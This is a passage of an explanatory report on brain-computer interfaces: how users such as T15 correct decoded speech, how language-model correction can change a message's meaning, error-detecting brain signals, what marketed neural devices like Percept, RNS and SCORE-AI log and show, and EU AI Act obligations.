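The decoder did better in formal tests, in which T15 repeated sentences from a screen. It got more than 99% of words right when he voiced them and 96.5% when he mouthed them silently, though he found mouthing less tiring. His sentences averaged about eleven words. If errors were independent, 96.5% word accuracy would leave about 68% of eleven-word sentences without a mistake. The share would be higher if errors clustered in the same sentences. Card and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy was not consistently as high in free conversation. A family that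 bought such a system because of its word accuracy might be surprised by how many sentences needed correcting.

### How T15 corrects a sentence

At first, T15 had to repeat the whole sentence if one word was wrong. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers and T15 replaced this with a correction screen, which went through three versions. The final version offers other candidate sentences and alternatives for single words. He can also add or delete words, or type on an on-screen keyboard. When he opened the screen, he got the sentence fully right 40% of the time with the first version, 41% with the second and 59% with the third. The time he spent on each attempt rose from 19 to 34 to 62 seconds, so he was apparently willing to take longer to get a sentence right.

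Correcting a sentence word by word slows conversation considerably. The sentences T15 successfully corrected this way averaged 18 words and took an average of 46 seconds to fix. At his usual 56 words a minute, he would have needed about 19 seconds to say a sentence of that length.

He therefore chooses what to correct. In an interview in the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), he said he normally tries to fix a sentence with one mistake but marks one that is "hot garbage" as incorrect and moves on. Three or four times a week he turns the rating feature off, either because his chair is too far from the eye tracker or because he needs to talk quickly in an emergency. This affects less than 1% of his sentences, but the correction button is on the rating screen, so he loses the usual chance to fix a sentence when a mistake could be serious.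 He also finds that the decoder does worse on sentences of three words or fewer, because they provide less context, and many urgent messages are that short.

T15 does all this without knowing why the decoder chose a word, which is a good reason to prioritize correction tools over heatmaps in a communication BCI. His ratings also affect later outputs, because sentences he confirms as correct become training data. But this evidence comes from one man, whose research team checked in with him twice a week and built features he asked for.

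### Fluent sentences the user didn't mean

T15 can spot wrong words that his listeners often can't. Every 80 milliseconds, the decoder estimates the probability of each of 39 English speech sounds. A language model then assembles the sounds into likely word sequences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and a larger language model re-ranks the best candidates. The output therefore consists of real words in a fairly natural order, even when it is wrong. T15 rated one sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", only mostly correct. A listener might guess that it contained an error, but not what T15 had tried to say.

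Less comical errors are harder to notice. The usual way to combine brain signals with a language model is

P(w | x) ∝ P(x | w) × P(w)

where x is the signal and w is a possible sentence. P(x | w) describes how well the signal fits the sentence, and P(w) how likely the sentence is in ordinary language. Suppose a user tries to say "call my niece". The signal fits "niece" three times as well as "nurse", which differs by one vowel, but the language model rates "call my nurse" as six times more likely. The combined odds are 2 to 1 for "nurse". The screen shows a perfectly sensible request, and a nurse comes.

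Misspellings show the reader that the decoder had trouble, but the language model removes them even when the sentence is still wrong. T15's system can also read his sentences aloud in a synthetic version of the voice he had before ALS, which may make a wrong sentence even more convincing.

How far a language model's output can depart from the brain signal depends on the model's place in the system. T15's language model ranks candidates that already have some support from his brain activity. *Connecting a P300 speller to a large language model*, a 2025 preprint, simulates a system in which the language model receives misspelled text and corrects it. (A P300 speller flashes letters on a screen and detects the brain's response, about 300 milliseconds later, to the one the user wants.) A model that receives only the text lacks the decoder's confidence in each letter, so it may change a reliable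 letter and keep an unreliable one. Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes a typing BCI that also ends with a language model. Two people with paralysis chose letters by attempting finger movements, and a predictive model processed the result.

Yesil Science's *AI changes the meaning of brain signals* (2026) summarises an August 2026 preprint in which Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues measured how often such corrections change a message's meaning. They added simulated typing errors to messages and had 20 open-weight language models correct them, producing more than 4.2 million outputs. Some of the text used vocabulary from message banking, in which people with ALS store phrases for later use. For this text, the models changed the meaning in 2.2% of outputs when there were no errors to correct, and in 60.3% when 40% of the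 characters were wrong.

Showing users the model's confidence would only partly solve the problem. Confidence was fairly good at separating faithful corrections from unfaithful ones (AUROC 0.83), but it was far too high. Among outputs with at least 90% confidence, 28.4% were unfaithful to the original message. A user who checked only low-confidence sentences would miss these errors.

The researchers also tried rules that told the models to edit cautiously or to leave a message alone when unsure. Even with the best rule, the models changed the meaning of 18 in every 100 messages. Once 20 to 30% of the characters were wrong, the models introduced fluent errors more often than they rescued messages. A user would then be better off with the misspelled text, because it looks unreliable.

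These rates probably overstate the danger for a system like T15's. The errors were simulated, the models had no access to brain signals, and no user could reject a bad correction. Deciding whether a meaning has changed is also partly subjective. In a check of 2,281 items, an ensemble of AI models agreed only moderately with the consensus of human raters (κ = 0.41). The simulation is better evidence for the trend than for the exact rates: as decoding gets worse, a language model that rewrites text becomes more likely to replace the message than to repair it.

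### Who wrote the sentence?

The same group tried to measure how much of a spelled message comes from the user. In a second preprint, which Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026) summarises, they re-decoded 3,373 letter selections that 47 people with ALS had made with P300 spellers. They combined the brain signal with 25 language models of very different sizes, then calculated how much the signal and the language model had each moved the final probabilities.

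On average, the language model accounted for 8.6% of the movement and the brain signal for the other 91.4%. The median for the language model was 2.9%, so it contributed very little in most cases but much more in some. In 4.4% of selections, or slightly less than one letter in a 20-letter message, the combined system chose the right letter when the brain signal alone would have produced a wrong one.

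For letter-by-letter spelling, this is reassuring. A fuller account of authorship would also count the letters that the brain signal had right but the language model changed, because there the software replaces what the user intended. The language model's share of authorship may be larger in speech BCIs, because it chooses between whole words and sentences. The analysis used old recordings, so it couldn't show how people adapt when they see the software's predictions.

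Who wrote a sentence can't be determined from a percentage. Someone who taps a suggested reply on her phone has typed none of it, but the message is still hers because she read it and chose to send it. By that standard, T15 is the author of every sentence he confirmed, however much the language model contributed. His authorship is doubtful for the sentences he left as mostly correct and those he produced with the rating turned off.

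This seldom matters in everyday conversation, because a listener can ask again. If the sentence states a decision about surgery or money, the listener should ask the user to confirm the exact wording. T15's ratings help with this, since Peracha and colleagues intended them to inform other people as well as the system. But if he pastes a sentence into an email, its rating probably won't be included.

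### Correcting a decoder without using it

T15 operates the correction screen with his eyes, so his corrections don't pass through the speech decoder that made the mistake. Many BCI users have no separate way to make corrections. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface*, a 2020 paper on spellers that people control by imagining movements, describes the drawbacks of three ways to undo an error. A separate switch requires some remaining movement. Reserving one imagined movement for "undo" takes up one of the few movements a decoder can tell apart. A backspace key in the speller is prone to the same decoding errors as the letters.

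The cost of that last option is easy to calculate. Suppose every selection, including a backspace, is right with probability p. After a wrong letter, the user has to delete it and enter the right one, and either step may fail and need correcting in turn. If N is the average number of selections per correct letter,

N = 1 + (1 − p) × 2N, which gives N = 1 / (2p − 1)

Backspace works worst for users with low accuracy, who need it most. Each letter takes an average of 1.25 selections at 90% accuracy, 2.5 at 70% and five at 60%. At 50%, the user creates errors as fast as she removes them and never finishes.

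Showing alternatives can save many of these steps, because one selection may replace a whole word. *Towards Predictive Communication*, a review of language models in BCIs, describes spellers that keep several candidates for each letter instead of requiring the user to go back. It also suggests reducing fluent errors by letting the language model consult external databases. These could supply the name of a user's grandchild or medication, but not what she means to say next. A list of alternatives helps only if it includes the right one. T15 used word-level editing for 91.2% of his successful corrections and a ready-made alternative sentence for only 8.8%, mostly when the sentence was short.

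Confirmation prevents an output from taking effect until the user accepts it. This suits anything the user can't take back, such as a spoken sentence, a payment or a movement of a robotic arm near someone's face. For everything else, it takes a lot of effort. If a decoder makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 commands, confirming every command requires 1,000 extra selections to catch those 20, and some of the confirmations will also go wrong.

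Users can also prevent some errors by changing the settings. T15's cursor decoder predicts every 10 milliseconds whether he is trying to click. It registers a click only if enough of these predictions within 70 milliseconds are positive, and he can raise or lower that threshold on the screen. He can notice that it clicks too easily without knowing how the decoder works. He can also turn off speech detection. Control of his computer's cursor pauses automatically when he looks at the BCI's own screen, so that he doesn't move the cursor by accident. If the eye tracker fails, a carer can operate the BCI's screen with a mouse.

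### Detecting errors from brain activity

People usually notice when a device does something they didn't intend, and their brain activity changes when they notice. A second decoder could detect this change and reverse the command. Building on their earlier experiments with monkeys, Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues (2018) argued that this would spare users the work and frustration of correcting errors themselves.

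Weger and colleagues tested the idea in a study published in *Nature Communications* in November 2026. They recorded brain activity from ten people with epilepsy who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical monitoring (BCI, Decoded, 2026, *When a brain interface should undo a command*). The participants steered a car in a simple racing game by making grasping movements, which the BCI decoded from brain activity. Sometimes the car changed lanes when the player didn't want it to. The study's preprint, *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface*, reports that activity related to these errors began in the anterior insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, and spread to the prefrontal cortex.

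In an analysis of the recordings, activity from the anterior insula distinguished unwanted lane changes from intended ones with a peak accuracy of 93%. This is not the accuracy of a working undo function, because each half-second window of data was centred on the time it represented and so included a quarter of a second that a live system would still have had to wait for.

Two of the ten people played with automatic correction switched on. For each, the researchers trained a classifier on the first second after a lane change and tuned it to limit false alarms. It caught about 75% of unwanted lane changes and wrongly flagged about 5% of intended ones. When it detected an error, the car returned to its old lane. Performance improved when the researchers pooled the two players' trials, although one benefited more than the other.

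This shows that live correction is possible under favourable conditions. Players had three or four seconds to avoid an obstacle, so a late correction could still be useful. They could also move their hands, unlike many of the people who need a BCI. The researchers counted only unwanted actions as errors. They excluded missed commands, where the player wanted to change lanes and nothing happened, because they couldn't establish exactly when those occurred. An undo function can't help with a missed command, since there is no action to reverse.

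Whether such a checker helps depends on how often the original decoder is wrong. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong commands and mistakenly reverses 5% of correct ones:

| Out of 1,000 commands | 100 start out wrong | 20 start out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong commands the checker reverses | 80 | 16 |
| Wrong commands it misses | 20 | 4 |
| Correct commands it reverses by mistake | 45 | 49 |
| Wrong outcomes that remain | 65 | 53 |

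The checker reduces the number of errors from 100 to 65 with the weaker decoder but raises it from 20 to 53 with the better one. This happens because the better decoder makes fewer mistakes for the checker to fix and produces more correct commands that it can wrongly reverse. The user of the better decoder would also find the checker maddening, because 49 of its 65 reversals would undo something she wanted.

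*BCI, Decoded* gives the general formula. If p is the share of commands that start out wrong, t the share of those that the checker catches and f the share of correct commands it reverses, then the share of wrong outcomes afterwards is

p × (1 − t) + (1 − p) × f

This is smaller than p only if p > f / (t + f). With t at 80% and f at 5%, the checker helps only if the original decoder is wrong more than 5.9% of the time. If the decoder is wrong 2% of the time and t is still 80%, the checker helps only if it reverses fewer than about 1.6% of correct commands.

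The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but some are usually worse than others. Reversing a correct cursor click makes the user click again, whereas an unwanted click may delete a file. In the example with 20 errors, the checker prevents 16 mistakes and causes 49, so it is still worthwhile if an unwanted command is more than about three times as bad as a reversed one. The formula also assumes that the user can repeat a command that the checker reversed, but the reversal is itself unexpected and might trigger another error signal. The checker is another decoder whose reasons the user can't see, and she needs a way to overrule it.

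False alarms do less harm when the software responds to a suspected error by slowing the cursor instead of undoing an action. Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, worked with four people with spinal cord injuries who used implanted BCIs to move a cursor. They trained a simple classifier to recognise brain activity from moments when the cursor was moving away from its target. When it detected this activity, the software cut the cursor's speed to 30% of the decoded value. This improved control, including in tasks for which the researchers hadn't calibrated the method. A false alarm only slows the cursor briefly, and the user can still see where it is going.

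Gontier and colleagues also found that brain activity changed at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor began to go the wrong way. The participants may have anticipated the error from the cursor's path, or the change may have been part of what caused the error. The signal would be useful for correction in either case, but it is not necessarily the user's considered objection to an output.

Speech decoders could use error signals too. *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (2025) reports that activity in the brain's speech area allowed a speech BCI to identify its own errors with up to 86% accuracy. If that figure applied equally to right and wrong outputs, automatic reversal would reduce errors only where more than 14% of outputs were wrong. That would rule out automatic reversal for single words in a system like T15's, but the signals could still be useful for highlighting doubtful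 sentences, since the user could dismiss a false alarm at a glance.

### When the user can't easily object

When someone can't speak, press a switch or reliably move her eyes, a carer can still ask her the same yes-or-no question several times. If the decoder reads each answer correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right 89.6% of the time and the majority of five 94.2%. But a badly calibrated decoder may keep giving the same wrong answer, and a tired user may get worse with each repetition. Asking the question both ways ("Did you mean your niece?" and "Did you mean someone else?") would at least reveal a decoder that always produces "yes".

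The person asking the questions can also distort the answers. Rajpura (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Brain-Computer Interface-driven Rehabilitation*, encountered this in work with three stroke survivors and three caregivers in India. The survivors had aphasia, which impairs the use of language, so they couldn't easily say what they wanted to know about a BCI. It helped to compare the AI's state to the signal bars on a phone, describe invented people in the same situation, offer two options at a time, and wait 15 to 30 seconds for a reply. Rajpura also found that experts sometimes overrode participants, and that facilitators could steer participants towards the answer the facilitators expected. Offering only two options makes it easier for users to answer but doesn't let them say that both are wrong.

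Stroke rehabilitation may be the BCI use where explanations matter most to the user. In Rajpura's prototype, a patient imagines moving her arm, and a motorised frame moves it if the decoder recognises the attempt in her EEG. If the arm stays still, she doesn't know whether she imagined the movement poorly, an electrode slipped or the decoder made a mistake, and each calls for a different response. A therapist could help her find out, but India has only 0.36 physiotherapists per 10,000 people, and many patients would have to practise alone. A display that distinguished a bad electrode from a weak signal would let her act on the problem.

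That is still a proposal. Rajpura plans to test explanations over 6 to 12 weeks in several rehabilitation centres and measure whether patients practise more and recover better. The findings so far concern how to ask people about explanations and come from very few participants. They suggest that patients, relatives and clinicians want different amounts of detail and trust different sources, so one display is unlikely to suit them all.

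People with closed-loop stimulators can face a harder problem, because they may not feel the stimulation change. A patient can't object to a mismatch she doesn't notice, and her brain may produce no error signal for a second decoder to detect. She may only notice later that she has had a bad afternoon. If she could press a button to mark the time, a clinician could compare it with the device's record of adjustments.

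A few matches would prove little, because if the device raises its stimulation for 30% of the day, about three in ten bad spells will fall within those periods by chance. A more convincing test would alternate between adaptive and fixed stimulation without telling the patient which was active, and compare her daily ratings. In the meantime, switching the device off may bring her symptoms back, so a button that returns it to known, fixed settings would often be safer.

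All of this depends on access to the record, which BCI users have begun to demand. BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026) makes recommendations in 13 areas for trials of implanted BCIs. People who had taken part in such trials developed the recommendations with two academics in online discussions over a year. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*, the coalition wants participants' brain data to count as their personal information. It also wants participants to be able to see their data whenever they want, and to share it with their own doctors without any embargo or confidentiality agreement preventing them.

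The coalition's founder, Ian Burkhart, had an implant for seven and a half years and spent two or three days a week in the laboratory. The recommendations reflect the priorities of people with that kind of experience, and it is unclear how many users share those priorities. The recommendations are also voluntary, although the coalition hopes they will lead to a binding code. The most useful one for a patient who wants to dispute what a device did may be the right to take the recording to another doctor, provided the device saved a recording and the doctor has the software to read it.

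## What published systems and marketed devices provide

Developers decide whether a device saves a recording, what its screen shows and who can switch the decoder off. Research papers are a poor guide to these choices because most examine models trained on data, while the main brain-sensing implants on the market follow rules that a clinician sets.

### Explanation methods in research papers

In a scoping review of AI in closed-loop medical neurotechnology, Schopp and colleagues found that only 14 of 161 papers, or about 9%, used an explanation method. They had searched five databases on 12 January 2025, screened 815 articles and kept the 161, all published since 2010. Six of the 14 ranked features by importance, four used SHAP, two used what the reviewers call feature relevance, one used Grad-CAM, and one used "generative causal explanations" of a model of depression.

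Most of the 14 explained a research finding or a prognosis, rather than an output that someone had to act on at the time. One identified factors, such as age and body mass index, that predicted complications of deep brain stimulation (DBS) surgery. Another used Shapley values to reduce the inputs to a model of tinnitus severity. Others looked for brain signals that distinguish medicated from unmedicated Parkinson's disease. The Grad-CAM paper is the 2024 study by Rajpura, Cecotti and Meena on how well models fit physiology. Such work may teach researchers something about a disease or a model, but it does not help a patient whose stimulator has just changed its settings.

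The 9% figure could be too high or too low. It includes a method that selects features before training, which doesn't explain any output. It also leaves out readable models unless the researchers applied an explanation method to them, and 30 of the 161 papers used linear discriminant analysis, a weighted sum whose weights anyone can print out. The share may be rising. The 14 papers counted all date from 2019 or later, and five of them are among the 32 published in 2024, or about 16%. Schopp and colleagues warn that explanations in this field are fragile because many studies had fewer than ten participants.

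The review also left out simple algorithms, including the threshold-based kind that adaptive stimulators for Parkinson's disease use today. That makes sense for a review of AI, but it means that the 9% figure describes research on learned models, and readers can infer very little from it about the devices patients have.

### Live explanations and logs

Schopp and colleagues think hardware is part of the reason for the low count. Five of the papers describe limits on an implant's memory, energy or computing power, and four stress that a BCI must decode in real time. For example, more sophisticated seizure detectors drain the battery faster, and using fewer EEG channels saves power. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would add a lot of computation, because it runs a network forwards and backwards 50 times to explain a single decision.

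Hardware probably isn't the reason for most of the gap, though. The review includes papers that analysed public datasets, presumably on ordinary computers, where SHAP would have required little more than extra computing time.

An implant also rarely needs to generate explanations in real time, because nobody would be there to read them. A doctor who wants to understand an earlier event needs an explanation reconstructed from logs. A hospital computer can produce one without using the implant's battery, if someone has saved the decoder's input and settings. Four papers propose moving the computing to the cloud, which would also provide capacity for explanations, but Schopp and colleagues note that this raises questions about the privacy and security of brain data.

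Limited storage is a bigger obstacle to explaining a decoder's output than limited computing power. Percept, a deep brain stimulation (DBS) implant made by Medtronic, measures the brain's electrical activity 250 times a second. At home it saves only the average power in one 5 Hz band every ten minutes, according to *Rhythms in longitudinal thalamic recordings are linked to seizure risk*, and it overwrites the oldest data after 60 days. Each saved number summarizes 150,000 measurements. If a neural network had used the raw signal, nobody could tell from that log what it had responded to. The decisions of a threshold rule are easier to reconstruct because the rule uses only the power, but a ten-minute average can still hide a brief rise that triggered a change in stimulation.

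### Three products compared

| | Percept in adaptive mode | RNS System | SCORE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Treating Parkinson's disease | Treating epilepsy | Reading routine EEGs |
| What makes the decision | One or two thresholds that a clinician sets | Detectors that a clinician sets | A trained neural network |
| Who can see the raw signal | The clinician, during a visit | The clinician, live or in saved recordings | Whoever reads the EEG |
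| Who can overrule it | The clinician; the patient can pause adaptation | The clinician; the patient can hold off stimulation with a magnet | Whoever reads the EEG |

### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved adaptive deep brain stimulation (aDBS) for Parkinson's disease on Percept implants in February 2025. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) notes that Medtronic had sold the feature in Japan since 2020. The implants already contained the disabled software, so a clinic could enable it without surgery. Citeline's *Medtronic Widens Parkinson’s aDBS Opportunity With Key US Approvals* reports that more than 40,000 people worldwide had a Percept implant, though far fewer may be using the adaptive mode.

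The algorithm compares P, the power of the brain signal in a chosen band between 8 and 30 Hz, with a lower threshold L and an upper threshold U:

- If P stays above U, stimulation rises gradually towards a maximum.
- If P stays below L, stimulation falls gradually towards a minimum.
- If P is between L and U, stimulation stays the same.

In single-threshold mode, the lower and upper thresholds (L and U) are equal. The clinician sets the thresholds and must set maximum and minimum stimulation to levels that are safe for that patient. Other settings control how long power (P) must stay past a threshold (up to six minutes with two thresholds and up to 30 seconds with one) and how fast the stimulation then changes. Nobody trains a model, and a clinician needs no special method to give a completely faithful explanation, such as "Power went above the upper threshold, so stimulation rose."

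A rule that is easy to read can still be hard to set, as Busch, Kaplan and colleagues found in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025). Their eight patients needed an average of 7.8 programming visits before they had satisfactory settings or gave up. At the first fine-tuning visit, stimulation was stuck at its maximum or minimum in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres. In one patient's right hemisphere, the lower threshold (L) was 110 and the upper threshold (U) was 270. The power rarely fell below 110, so stimulation stayed at its maximum for most of the day. The clinicians could diagnose the problem because the log plots power and stimulation together over days, and they raised the thresholds to 250 and 500.

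Faults in the signal were harder to recognise. When one patient walked, the device counted movement artefacts as brain activity and raised the stimulation. Dyskinesia, the involuntary movement that too much stimulation can cause, may start a vicious circle in which the movements raise the measured power, the device responds with more stimulation, and the movements get worse. The explanation "power went above the upper threshold" would mislead the doctor, because the extra power didn't come from the brain. The doctor could easily miss this, because the explanation would be faithful at every step and would seem plausible, since high power in this band usually goes with stiffness and slowness.

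Schopp and colleagues describe two layers of opacity, one in the algorithm and one in the brain signal. In this device, only the brain signal is still opaque. Busch and colleagues confirmed the walking artefact by recording the signal in the clinic while the patient walked. They then lowered the maximum, used only the signal from the less affected hemisphere, and made the device wait 3.6 seconds before responding. These steps required access to the signal but no explanation method.

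The limits also kept the errors fairly small. For patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation, the gap between the minimum and maximum current averaged 0.58 milliamps, compared with a typical fixed setting of about 2 milliamps. Patients still had side effects during the adjustment period, including worse dyskinesia and slurred speech. Six of the eight chose to keep the adaptive mode. They rated their well-being higher with it (an average of 6.7, versus 5.9 without it), but they knew which mode was on.

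### What a Percept patient can see and change

The clinician's tablet shows signal power and stimulation live. *Medtronic Percept™ recorded LFP pre-processing to remove noise and cardiac signals* reports that the tablet can record the signal at full resolution, 250 times a second, in the clinic, whereas at home the implant saves only ten-minute averages. The tablet also warns of some artefacts. *Pallidal alpha activity is an electrophysiological biomarker of symptom severity* reports that recordings were repeated up to five times when such alerts appeared. Such a warning could be more useful to a busy clinician than a relevance map, because it indicates that the input may be bad before anyone tries to interpret it.

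The patient gets a handset with an app. The screens in Medtronic's *Percept™ PC Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) patient handbook* show battery levels, groups of settings, the stimulation level and buttons for recording events, but no brain signal. The patient can pause adaptive therapy, which returns the stimulator to a fixed level the clinician has chosen. The handbook warns that switching the stimulator off altogether can cause a medical emergency for some people. The app needs a charged handset and a charged communicator, a separate device that links the handset to the implant. The FDA's summary rules out the implant for people who can't operate the patient device and have no one to help.

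The event buttons let the patient record a complaint. If the clinician has set them up, the patient can press one when taking medication or noticing a symptom, and the app saves the time and current settings. *At-Home Data* describes events as 30-second snapshots of brain activity that the user triggers, alongside the continuous ten-minute log. In one of Busch and colleagues' patients, event markers showed that tremor tended to return when stimulation was at its minimum, especially just before the next dose of medication, so the clinicians raised the minimum from 2.2 to 2.4 milliamps. The patient had in effect challenged the device's decisions and got them corrected, but later returned to continuous stimulation because of persistent walking problems.

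The implant stores only 60 days of data, which limits how long patients have to raise such complaints. By June, it will have overwritten the data from a bad week in March, and that data is lost unless a clinic downloaded it first. Clinics can export the data as files, but the researchers who recorded those artefact alerts used custom code to analyse theirs, and a second doctor may not have software that opens the files easily. Interviewed clinicians complained that manufacturers withhold training data, but the patient's own log matters more in an individual dispute.

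### Responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy

NeuroPace's RNS System is an implant that watches for a patient's seizure activity and responds with brief electrical pulses. The clinician builds its detectors from a small set of measurements. One is line length, the total distance the signal travels up and down over a short period:

line length = Σ |xₜ − xₜ₋₁|

Here xₜ is the voltage at time t. The sum grows when the waves get taller or faster, as they often do in a seizure. Other detectors detect activity in a chosen frequency range or measure the area under the signal. A clinician can define up to four patterns on up to two channels. Several patterns are harder to follow than a single threshold, but she can look up every setting and watch the signal live while she changes it. Some teams leave stimulation off for about the first month and compare the detections with the patient's seizure diary,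 so they can find a bad detector before it triggers stimulation.

Unlike Percept's ten-minute averages, the data saved by NeuroPace's RNS System include stretches of the recording itself, known as electrocorticograms (ECoGs). The patient collects the data by holding a wand over the implant, then sends them to a database. An older guide, NeuroPace's *Remote Monitor Manual Dial up Connection*, recommends collecting data at least daily and sending them at least weekly. According to the guide, the doctor can view the data and will use them to adjust the settings at later visits. NeuroPace's *RNS® System Programming Manual* (2026) covers both the database and the tablet clinicians use to program the implant. Patients also have a magnet, described in NeuroPace's *Patient Manual* (2025). Swiping it over the implant saves a recording, and holding it there stops stimulation until the patient removes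 it.

RNS clinicians have too much data. In an interview with NeurologyLive, a specialist called the recordings unprecedented but said they could take a lot of time to review, and that trends over years were hard to see unless someone condensed them. NeuroPace now sells a tool for this, the *AI ECoG Assistant*, which picks out "ECoGs of Interest" in the database, counts them by month and shows what times of day they occurred. The company describes it as its first FDA-approved AI application.

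The AI therefore runs in the review software, not the implant, and doesn't trigger any pulses, but its counts may persuade a doctor to change a drug or a detector. NeuroPace gives the software's sensitivity as 93%, so it would miss about 7 in every 100 recordings of interest. That figure doesn't show how many unimportant recordings it flags. A doctor can open the flagged recordings and judge them, but, as with the software that sped up review of newborns' EEG, she has little reason to open the others. Checking a random sample of unflagged recordings would be an easy safeguard. Limited computing power doesn't rule out explanations here either, because the recordings are already on a computer with plenty of power to explain why the software flagged one.

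### EEG-reading software

SCORE-AI is a clearer case of an opaque decoder on the market. Its developers trained it on 30,493 routine EEGs labelled by 17 experts (Ryvlin, Beniczky and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy*). It sorts recordings into normal and abnormal, and divides the abnormal ones by whether they contain epilepsy-like activity and how widespread the abnormality is. A company sells it inside an EEG reader as autoSCORE, with approval in the United States, the European Union and Australia.

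The model also receives the patient's age and sex. This is sensible, since normal EEG changes with age, but a heatmap drawn over the EEG would not show either input. If someone entered the wrong age, the error could affect the label without showing on the trace.

SCORE-AI has been tested more widely than most decoders. Its developers compared it with 11 experts on 100 EEGs from several centres and with routine clinical readings of 9,785 EEGs from one centre. A later study tested it on 104 patients from a different population, recorded on different equipment. That study used health records and long-term follow-up as the reference standard, rather than a vote of EEG readers. In a review, Ryvlin and colleagues report that the model performed about as well as experienced readers in all these tests, with an accuracy of 85 to 92% depending on the task. Nobody adjusted the model between tests. Some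 of the review's authors helped develop SCORE-AI, so a hospital might still want to check it on its own recordings.

*Rewiring the brain* gives SCORE-AI a specificity of 90%, against 73.3% for the consensus of three experts, and a sensitivity of 86.7%, against their 93.3%. The test was probably small, because 30 positive and 30 negative recordings would produce these percentages. If the test was that size, the model raised five fewer false alarms than the experts and missed two more of the recordings it should have flagged. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake does more harm.

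Ryvlin and colleagues describe the model's outputs and tests but not what autoSCORE shows on screen or logs. A neurologist can at least open the same recording and disagree with the label. She can confirm "epilepsy-like activity" by finding a few convincing discharges, but to confirm "normal" she has to read the whole recording, in which case the software saves her no time.

Access to the raw signal is also little help to someone who can't read it. Ryvlin and colleagues hope that cloud software and cheap EEG equipment will bring expert-level reading to places with few specialists. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.6 neurologists per million people. A health worker there could have the full recording but no practical way to tell whether the software's label was wrong. An explanation that pointed to a particular discharge could help her get a second opinion, because a distant specialist could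 check that part of the recording in a minute or two.

### Is opacity the main barrier?

The review by Schopp and colleagues doesn't show that opacity is a primary obstacle to wider adoption of AI in neurotechnology, though they call it one for healthcare in general. Four of the 161 papers they reviewed connect explainability with trust or clinical acceptance, about as many as discuss hardware limits. Remarks in so few technical papers can't show which obstacle is bigger, or that any clinic turned down a device because it was opaque.

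For the marketed devices, other problems seem to matter more at present than explainability. The algorithm for adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) fits in three lines, yet Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* that its uptake is still at an early stage. The difficulties they describe are mostly unreliable signals, artefacts, choosing suitable patients and finding good settings. In ADAPT-PD, a home trial with 68 participants, the researchers excluded about a third of participants from the analysis because these people couldn't tolerate adaptive stimulation or had brain signals that weren't good enough. A better explanation of the algorithm wouldn't have helped them. Regulators in three major markets approved SCORE-AI although nobody can follow its calculation.

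A simpler explanation for the lack of opaque implants in clinics is that few are ready. *Rewiring the brain* describes AI-assisted EEG reading as approaching clinical readiness, but stimulators driven by machine learning as early-stage and highly investigational. Implanted BCIs, which rely on learned decoders, are only beginning to enter long-term home use, and Tu (2026) notes that the groups studied are small. Most of these devices haven't got far enough for a hospital to refuse them, so opacity can't yet have kept many out of routine care.

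Opacity may have had its effect earlier, however. A manufacturer might choose thresholds because regulators and neurologists can follow them, and the opaque alternative would then never reach the market. Limited battery power would lead to the same choice, so no one can tell from the finished products which reason mattered. Better evidence would come from offering clinicians a threshold algorithm and a learned one that run on the same implant and work equally well in trials. If most still chose the threshold, opacity would be a real barrier. Approval also doesn't guarantee routine use, and Ryvlin and colleagues themselves call for studies of SCORE-AI's effect in practice.

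Learned models could also be used to choose these devices' settings. In *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, Medtronic describes a critical need for easier-to-use, more automated programming software, which is understandable when a patient may need eight visits. *AI-DBS study* describes a plan to use AI to derive "neuronal fingerprints" from Percept recordings. If software chooses the thresholds, a clinician will still be able to see that stimulation rises when power exceeds 270, but may not know why the threshold is 270. The log would then have to record who or what chose each setting, and from which data.

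## Legal rights to an explanation and to contest a decision

A log helps a patient only if someone is legally required to hand it over. In the European Union, the most relevant rules are the AI Act and the laws on data protection, medical devices and product liability. None of them gives every patient a right to an explanation of what a decoder did, although some neurotechnology researchers have read the AI Act that way.

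### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by a safety law listed in Annex I, such as medical device law, and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, such as pricing health insurance.

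AI decoders sold as medical devices normally fall under the Annex I route. A table in guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) shows that AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III meet the conditions for this route. EU law puts all active implants in class III and most diagnostic software in class IIa or higher. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use don't meet the conditions, so a university clinic could develop an EEG decoder for its own wards without taking on these duties.

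A decoder built into a stimulator must also count as a safety component. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it counts as one if its failure could endanger someone's health, and failures include false positives, false negatives and delays. A learned decoder that could wrongly raise stimulation would qualify. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

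The adaptive mode on today's Percept implants probably isn't AI under the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A clinician writes Percept's rule by setting the thresholds. The Act would cover a stimulator with a learned decoder, and perhaps software that chose the thresholds.

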